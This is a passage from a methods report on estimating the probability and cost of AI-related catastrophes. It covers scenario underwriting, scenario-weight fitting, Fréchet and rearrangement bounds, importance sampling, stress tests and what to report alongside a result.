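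### Scenario writing with underwriting

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, adds probabilities to the terrorism exercise. After each round of scenario writing and underwriting, the agency that wrote the story combines the underwriters' estimates of its frequency and cost with those for events that have really happened. It then publishes the result and writes the next story. The expected yearly loss is the sum, over all the events, of

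frequency per year × average loss.

A story with a frequency of 0.2% a year and a loss of $500 billion therefore adds $1 billion a year to the total.

A detailed story also determines which harms occur together. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. An underwriter can estimate medical costs, lost business and the cost of closing the subway from the same story, without having to choose a correlation between them.

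For the three-driver example, the writers could describe different stories in which all three drivers might occur together, and the analyst could add up the stories' probabilities. The stories must not overlap. "A bank fails during an AI race" and "a cyberattack during an AI race ruins a bank" could be the same event, which the sum would then count twice. The sum also leaves out the probability of any story that nobody has written.

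Carpenter and colleagues tested the method only in a mathematical model. They prove that an analyst who ignores some imagined catastrophes will underestimate the expected loss. But they measure this error against the method's own estimate, so the proof can't show that the underwriters' numbers are accurate. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent because insurers are asked for losses and not for probabilities, which are harder to estimate for unprecedented events.

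The writers and underwriters are separate because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is, and underwriters who didn't write it may judge it more skeptically. But the estimate will still be too high if the underwriters share the writers' fears, and it may be too low if they rely on past claims. The model also treats catastrophes as occurring independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may cascade, for example from a damaged power grid to financial markets, and leave this to later work.

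### Fitting weights to economic scenarios

Central banks have a related problem, because their staff write scenarios without assigning them probabilities and separately produce probability distributions that aren't tied to any story. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) introduced a method for connecting the two. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, applied the method to scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had written before and after the 2008 crisis.

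The method treats the central forecast and each scenario as a probability distribution and mixes them:

mixture = w0 × central forecast + w1 × scenario 1 + w2 × scenario 2 + ...

The weights add up to one. A computer chooses them so that the mixture matches a reference distribution as closely as possible. In a simplified version with one threshold, suppose a recession has a 1% chance in the central forecast and a 60% chance in a crash scenario, while the reference gives 7%. The crash scenario's weight w must then satisfy

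0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w = 0.07,

which gives about 10%. With a reference of 25%, the weight would be about 41%.

The first test used scenarios from December 2007, the month the US recession began. In the staff's "credit crunch" scenario, the economy shrank by 0.4% in 2008. Adrian and colleagues fitted the weights to two forecasts from the time. The New York Fed's forecast gave a 25% chance of negative growth, and a survey of professional forecasters gave 7%. The second test used scenarios from December 2018, a calmer period, and two statistical forecasts.

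| Reference distribution | Weight on central forecast | Weight on financial crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, December 2007 | 24% | 24% |
| Professional forecasters, December 2007 | 31% | 1% |
| New York Fed method, December 2018 | 48% | 7% |
| Federal Reserve Board method, December 2018 | 87% | 0.3% |

Each year's scenarios were the same for both references, so the large differences come entirely from the reference. The equal weights in the first row result from a rule that no scenario may weigh more than the central forecast. Without that rule, the credit crunch might have received more than 24%.

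*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* warns that the weights are probabilities only if all the distributions come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. A scenario can also get a low weight because it resembles the central forecast. The "greater housing correction" scenario got a low weight for this reason in 2007, although housing was central to the crisis.

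The method was more useful for showing what the scenarios lacked. Even the best mixture matched the New York Fed's distribution poorly, because none of the staff's scenarios was severe enough. An analyst could check a set of AI-crash scenarios the same way, using a central bank's forecast distribution as the reference. But nobody has a tested reference distribution for AI catastrophes, so fitting weights to a guessed one would only restate the guess.

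The method also doesn't solve the problem of dependence. Adrian and colleagues extended the 2018 test to growth and inflation together, and the weight on a scenario of slower growth abroad rose from 17% to 38%. This required a joint reference distribution, which they built by combining two marginals with a Gaussian copula. They estimated its correlation from economic data, assumed no tail dependence, and called the result "at best a second-best solution". They explain that researchers have made much more progress on the tails of single economic variables than on how those variables behave together. That is true even for growth and inflation, which have decades of data.

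## Bounding, testing and reporting the result

An analyst who can't justify any particular dependence can still bound the result, because the marginal distributions alone rule out many values. The range may be wide, but it shows how much a precise-looking estimate relies on the assumed dependence.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Take three events with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. All three can't occur together more often than the least likely of them occurs alone. The chance that at least one of them doesn't occur is at most (1 − p1) + (1 − p2) + (1 − p3), which puts a floor under the chance that all three do:

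max(0, p1 + p2 + p3 − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(p1, p2, p3).

Similar reasoning gives

max(p1, p2, p3) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p1 + p2 + p3).

These are the Fréchet bounds. In the three-driver example, they put the probability of all three drivers between 0% and 10%, and the probability of at least one between 10% and 30%. Every value in these ranges is possible. Both probabilities are 10% if the drivers always occur together, and they are 0% and 30% if no two ever coincide. The independent model's 0.1% for all three is therefore close to the most optimistic value the marginals allow.

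Partial knowledge of dependence narrows the ranges.

| What the analyst knows besides the three 10% chances | All three | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 10% | 10% to 30% |
| All three occur together, and all three stay away together, at least as often as under independence | 0.1% to 10% | 10% to 27.1% |
| Each pair coincides 3.24% of the time | 0% to 3.24% | 20.3% to 23.5% |

The second row follows a pattern that *Risk bounds and partial dependence information* (Rüschendorf, 2016) describes for total losses. Knowing that risks are positively dependent raises the lower bound but typically changes the upper bound little. An analyst who knows only that the drivers reinforce each other has therefore typically learned little about how bad the result could be.

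The third row uses the pairwise figure from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. All three drivers can't coincide more often than any two of them do, so the upper bound falls from 10% to 3.24%. The range for at least one driver comes from

P(at least one) = 30% − 3 × 3.24% + P(all three) = 20.28% + P(all three).

Three pairwise judgments thus remove about two-thirds of the first range and five-sixths of the second, without any choice of copula.

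### Probability boxes

The Fréchet bounds take the marginals as given. An analyst who is unsure of those too can represent each uncertain marginal with a probability box, a pair of cumulative curves with the driver's true curve between them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes ways to build one.

Suppose an analyst knows only that a disease outbreak would cost at least 5 million, at most 20 million and 10 million on average. The chance that it costs more than 15 million could be anything from zero to 50%. It can't be higher, because the average would exceed 10 million even if all the remaining outbreaks cost only 5 million.

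This example comes from Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, which carries such boxes through a model in three steps:

1. Cut each driver's probability scale into slices, for example 20 slices of 5% each. The box turns every slice into an interval of possible values.
2. For each combination of slices, find the smallest and largest outcome the model can produce.
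3. Give each combination a probability. Under independence this is the product of the slices' probabilities, and a copula gives other values. If the dependence is unknown, a computer searches all the assignments that preserve the marginals for the lowest and highest chance of passing the threshold.

Iskandar applied the method to a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease, under eleven assumptions about dependence. Assuming independence throughout, the chance of a loss above 3 million was between zero and 47.7%. Across all eleven assumptions, the upper bound varied only from 46.2% to 52.5%. Most of the width of the range therefore came from vague information about infection rates and outbreak costs, and better data on those would have helped more than a better copula. The figures also contain some numerical error. One assumption gave a slightly narrower range for the median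 loss than a more restrictive assumption whose forms of dependence it includes, which can't happen with exact bounds.

If each driver in the three-driver example has a chance between 5% and 20%, the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.0125% and 0.8% when the drivers are independent, and between zero and 20% when their dependence is unknown. The calculation is simple here, but it grows quickly in larger models. Twenty drivers, each divided into five slices, give about 95 trillion combinations.

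### The worst case for a total loss

Many simulations add up losses instead of checking whether several events coincide. A common measure of risk is the loss that is exceeded in only a given share of cases. For a total, this measure can be higher under some other form of dependence than when all the losses rise together.

In this example, each of three losses is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $30 billion in the worst 1% of its cases. The table shows two ways to combine these values.

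| Equally likely cases within the worst 1% | All rise together | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 |
| Second | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 |
| Third | 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 | 30 + 10 + 20 = 60 |

If the losses rise together, the total in the worst 1% of cases is at least $30 billion. After the rearrangement, it is always $60 billion in those cases, so an insurer that wanted enough capital for 99% of cases would need twice as much.

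Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf turned this idea into the rearrangement algorithm in 2013. The analyst fills each column of a table with many equally likely values from the tail of one risk. The computer reorders one column so that its largest values share rows with the smallest sums of the other columns. It repeats this column by column until the smallest row total stops rising. That total approximates the worst possible value.

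In *Bounds on total economic capital*, Aas and Puccetti (2014) applied the algorithm to DNB, Norway's largest bank. DNB wanted enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.03% of years, which is about the default rate of AA-rated companies. It modeled six kinds of risk separately and, because it had no joint data, joined the models with a t-copula chosen by experts.

| Dependence between the six risks | Capital needed, billion kroner |
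|---|---|
| Best case | 62.2 |
| Independent | 66.2 |
| t-copula with 6 degrees of freedom (DNB's choice) | 77.9 |
| All rise together | 93.8 |
| Worst case | 105.9 |

The worst case is 36% above DNB's own figure and 13% above the figure for losses that all rise together. The best case is only slightly below the figure for independent losses because credit risk alone requires 61.9 billion kroner. With more risks, the worst case can be further above the figure for losses that rise together. In one of Rüschendorf's examples, with 648 losses that have a tail index of 2, it is more than twice that figure.

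Aas and Puccetti also warn that a low correlation does not protect against the worst case, which depends only on how the tails combine and can occur even when the correlation is zero. The algorithm's result is also approximate. DNB could generate 2.5 million simulated values each for credit risk and two of the other risks, but only 750 of the values for each risk fell in the worst 0.03%. In a test on similar risks with a known answer, using that many values gave errors of up to about half a percent. *The Rearrangement Algorithm project*, a web page for users of the method, lists proving that the algorithm converges as an open problem.

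### When the bounds are too wide

Rüschendorf considers bounds based on marginals alone typically too wide for practical use. For a portfolio of 10,000 loans that each have a 4.9% chance of default, these bounds put the 95th percentile of the share of loans that default anywhere from zero to 98%. It could reach 98% because nearly all the defaults might fall within the same 5% of cases.

The usual reply is to add whatever is known about dependence. If the lender also knows the variance of total defaults, the upper bound for level α is

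mean + standard deviation × √(α / (1 − α)).

Here the mean share is 4.9%, the standard deviation is 2.71% and α is 0.95, so the upper bound falls to 4.9% + 2.71% × 4.36 = 16.7%. The lower bound rises to 4.3%. Three standard industry models all give about 10%. Their agreement could give a lender false confidence, since the marginals and the variance permit anything from 4.3% to 16.7%. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) finds that knowing the distribution of the largest or smallest of several risks also typically improves the bounds significantly.

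But extra information doesn't always narrow the range. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, assume that an analyst trusts a fitted model in the center of the data but not in the tails. In one example, the model adds up 20 independent normal quantities, and the analyst doubts it only when at least one of them is in its most extreme 0.1%. This happens in 2% of cases, yet the standard deviation of the sum could be 26% higher than the model implies. They also find that the range for losses at very high confidence levels can stay wide even if the analyst knows the joint distribution almost completely. AI catastrophes are extreme events with far less data, so their bounds will usually stay wide.

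A wide range can still settle a decision. If a regulator accepts any risk below 5%, the pairwise judgments in the three-driver example are enough, because the probability can't exceed 3.24%. If the limit is 1%, those judgments aren't enough, and the regulator should know that approval would depend on the choice of copula.

Iskandar describes several rules for choosing between options when each result is a range. A cautious decision-maker can pick the option with the best worst case. This rule favors safeguards that fail 2% of the time over ones that fail 10% of the time, because they cut the upper bound on catastrophe from 10% to 2% whatever the dependence. A stricter rule prefers an option only if its worst result beats the other's best, so it can't rank 0–2% against 0–10%. That seems too strict here. If the new safeguards fail only when the old ones would also have failed, they can't raise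 the risk under any joint distribution. Comparing the options under one joint distribution at a time would show this.

### How many runs are enough

Random sampling adds an error of its own. If a simulation with n runs estimates a probability p, the standard error as a share of p is

√((1 − p) / (n × p)), or about 1 / √(n × p).

Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that estimating a small probability p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p simulation runs. A probability of 0.1% therefore takes about 100,000 runs, and one in a billion takes about 100 billion, enough in either case to produce about 100 catastrophes. A simulation with 10,000 runs and no catastrophe doesn't show that the risk is zero, because a true probability of 0.03% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

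Averages of fat-tailed losses need even more runs. Cutting the error to a tenth normally takes 100 times as many runs, but with a tail index of 1.5 it takes about 1,000 times as many. At an index of 1 or less, the average never converges because the mean is infinite.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by producing catastrophes more often and correcting for it afterwards. With independent drivers in the three-driver example, it works like this:

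1. Choose new sampling probabilities that make catastrophe common, such as 50% for each driver instead of 10%.
2. Draw the runs from these. All three drivers now occur in 12.5% of runs.
3. Weight each run by its original probability divided by its new one. For a catastrophic run this is (0.1 / 0.5)³ = 0.008.
4. Add up the weights of the catastrophic runs and divide by the total number of runs. The expected result is 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.1%, as it should be.

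With importance sampling, about 700 runs here give the accuracy that previously took 100,000. In a model with dependent drivers, each run's weight has to be based on the joint probability of the whole run, including any regime. DNB uses the method for credit risk because even 5 million ordinary simulations didn't give the accuracy it wanted.

A poor choice of sampling distribution can make the estimate worse than ordinary sampling. Owen simulates a software project with ten tasks of random length and asks how often it takes more than 70 days. Ordinary sampling produced two such delays in 10,000 runs, which gives an estimate of 0.02%. Owen then made every task four times as long on average, but a single run received 43% of the total weight, and the 10,000 runs contained about as much information as five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date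 worked much better. With 200,000 runs, it gave a probability of 0.0032%, with a standard error of about 1% of that value. The estimate from ordinary sampling was therefore about six times too high.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole route to disaster. Owen shows an automatic method for estimating how often the larger of two normally distributed quantities exceeds 6. The method concentrates on one quantity, rarely draws high values of the other, and gives an estimate of about half the true probability. Similarly, a simulation of AI scenarios tuned to produce catastrophes through a race could miss those that begin with a war.

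The estimated standard error may not reveal such a failure. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that it will probably look small after a number of runs that does not depend on how hard the problem is. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, with 1% as a possible limit. This check can also fail if the runs that would have the largest weights are so rare that none has appeared yet.

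It is safer to draw some runs from the original distribution. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) shows that this limits the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. The analyst can also add a separate sampling distribution for each known route to catastrophe, though this does not help with unknown routes.

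### A sequence of tests

More runs and better sampling only make the answer to the chosen model more precise. To find out how much the answer depends on the model, the analyst has to change the assumptions:

1. Run the model with independent drivers, with the chosen dependence and with dependence close to the maximum.
2. Replace the copula with others of the same overall strength. Kendall's tau is a better measure to hold fixed than Pearson's correlation, since it doesn't change with the marginals.
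3. Vary each driver's probability and tail index over the range that the evidence allows.
4. Change the most influential assumptions together.
5. Start from the catastrophe and work out which combinations of drivers lead to it.

The next table applies the first three tests to the probability that all three drivers occur. The baseline is a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of one-third.

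| Version of the model | All three drivers occur |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6% |
| Independent drivers | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 4.1% |
| Correlation of 0.95 | 6.8% |
| t-copula, 4 degrees of freedom, same tau | 2.1% |
| Gumbel copula, same tau | 3.5% |
| Clayton copula, same tau, linking the bad extremes | 3.6% |
| Each driver has a 5% chance | 0.5% |
| Each driver has a 20% chance | 5.0% |

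The choice of copula more than doubles the result, but two other assumptions matter more. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the result by about ten, and so does raising each driver's own chance from 5% to 20%. The effects also compound, so a 20% chance for each driver with a correlation of 0.8 gives a result of about 10%.

The table omits tail indices because they change only the size of the damage. If severe shocks start at $1 trillion and the drivers are independent, the average shock in a catastrophic run costs $1.5 trillion with a tail index of 3, $3 trillion with an index of 1.5 and $11 trillion with an index of 1.1.

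Near-maximal dependence isn't always the worst case. It lowers the risk when any one driver is enough to cause a catastrophe, and when the outcome is a sum of losses, the rearrangement algorithm may find a worse dependence structure.

Reverse stress testing works backwards from the catastrophe: the analyst collects the catastrophic runs and looks for what they share. In the earlier example with a race between developers, 99.9% of the catastrophes happen during a race, so the result depends almost entirely on how likely a race is and how often each driver occurs in one. Effort spent on the 2.5% chances outside a race would be wasted. For a total loss, the final table of the rearrangement algorithm lists the combinations that produce the worst case. Aas and Puccetti find that in these combinations either one loss is enormous on its own or several moderately large losses add up to the threshold,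 rather than every loss being extreme at once.

Catastrophic runs can contain only the kinds of events the modeler included, so a reverse stress test should also start from catastrophes described outside the simulation. The analyst can ask experts to describe a catastrophe, then list the events it requires and check whether any run could contain them. If a disaster requires an AI-enabled attack on banks during a war, and the model excludes wars, no number of runs will produce it.

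### The chance that the model is wrong

All these tests stay within models that the analyst has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this limits how small an estimate anyone should believe. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

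P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a study puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that the study has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's estimate, and lowering that estimate further would hardly change it.

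A flaw rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

*Probing the Improbable* divides the chance that a risk argument is sound into three parts: the chance that the theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. If these were 99%, 80% and 95% for an AI scenario simulation, the whole argument would have a 75% chance of being sound. Suppose the simulation estimates a risk of 0.001%, and the risk would be 1% if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then about 0.25%, almost all of it from the possible flaw. These percentages are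 invented, but a high flaw rate is realistic for this field. For example, a coding error in the *AI 2027* forecast moved its median by nine months.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but point out that when an estimate is close to zero, practically any other value is higher. The probability of catastrophe given a flaw is a harder problem, because there is rarely any evidence about it. A critic can make any tiny risk look serious by choosing a large number for this probability. The formula can't prevent this, but a critic who uses it has to state the number, which a reader can then reject.

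A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two models each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If a tenth of each model's flaws come from a shared source, such as the same data or the same equation, that chance rises to about 1.8%. Two models from one research group probably share much more than a tenth of their flaws.

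### What to report

Readers can judge a simulated probability only if they know the assumptions behind it. The table lists six items to publish with any result and fills them in for the baseline above, assuming an expert supplied the pairwise judgments. If the estimate is very small, the analyst should also report the assumed chance that the analysis is flawed and the risk if it is.

| Item | Entry for the three-driver example |
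|---|---|
| Exclusions | Wars, deliberate slowdowns of AI development, and any feedback from one year to the next |
| Sources of dependence | An expert's judgment that each pair of drivers coincides about 3.2% of the time, modeled with a Gaussian copula and no named common cause |
| Tail choices | Shocks above $1 trillion have a tail index of 1.5, tested from 1.1 to 3 |
| Bounds | 1.6% estimated; 0% to 10% from the marginals alone; 0% to about 3.2% with the pairwise judgments |
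| Number of runs | 100,000 ordinary runs, for a standard error of 0.04 percentage points |
| Assumption that moves the answer most | Each driver's 10% chance: values from 5% to 20% give 0.5% to 5.0%. Correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 matter almost as much |
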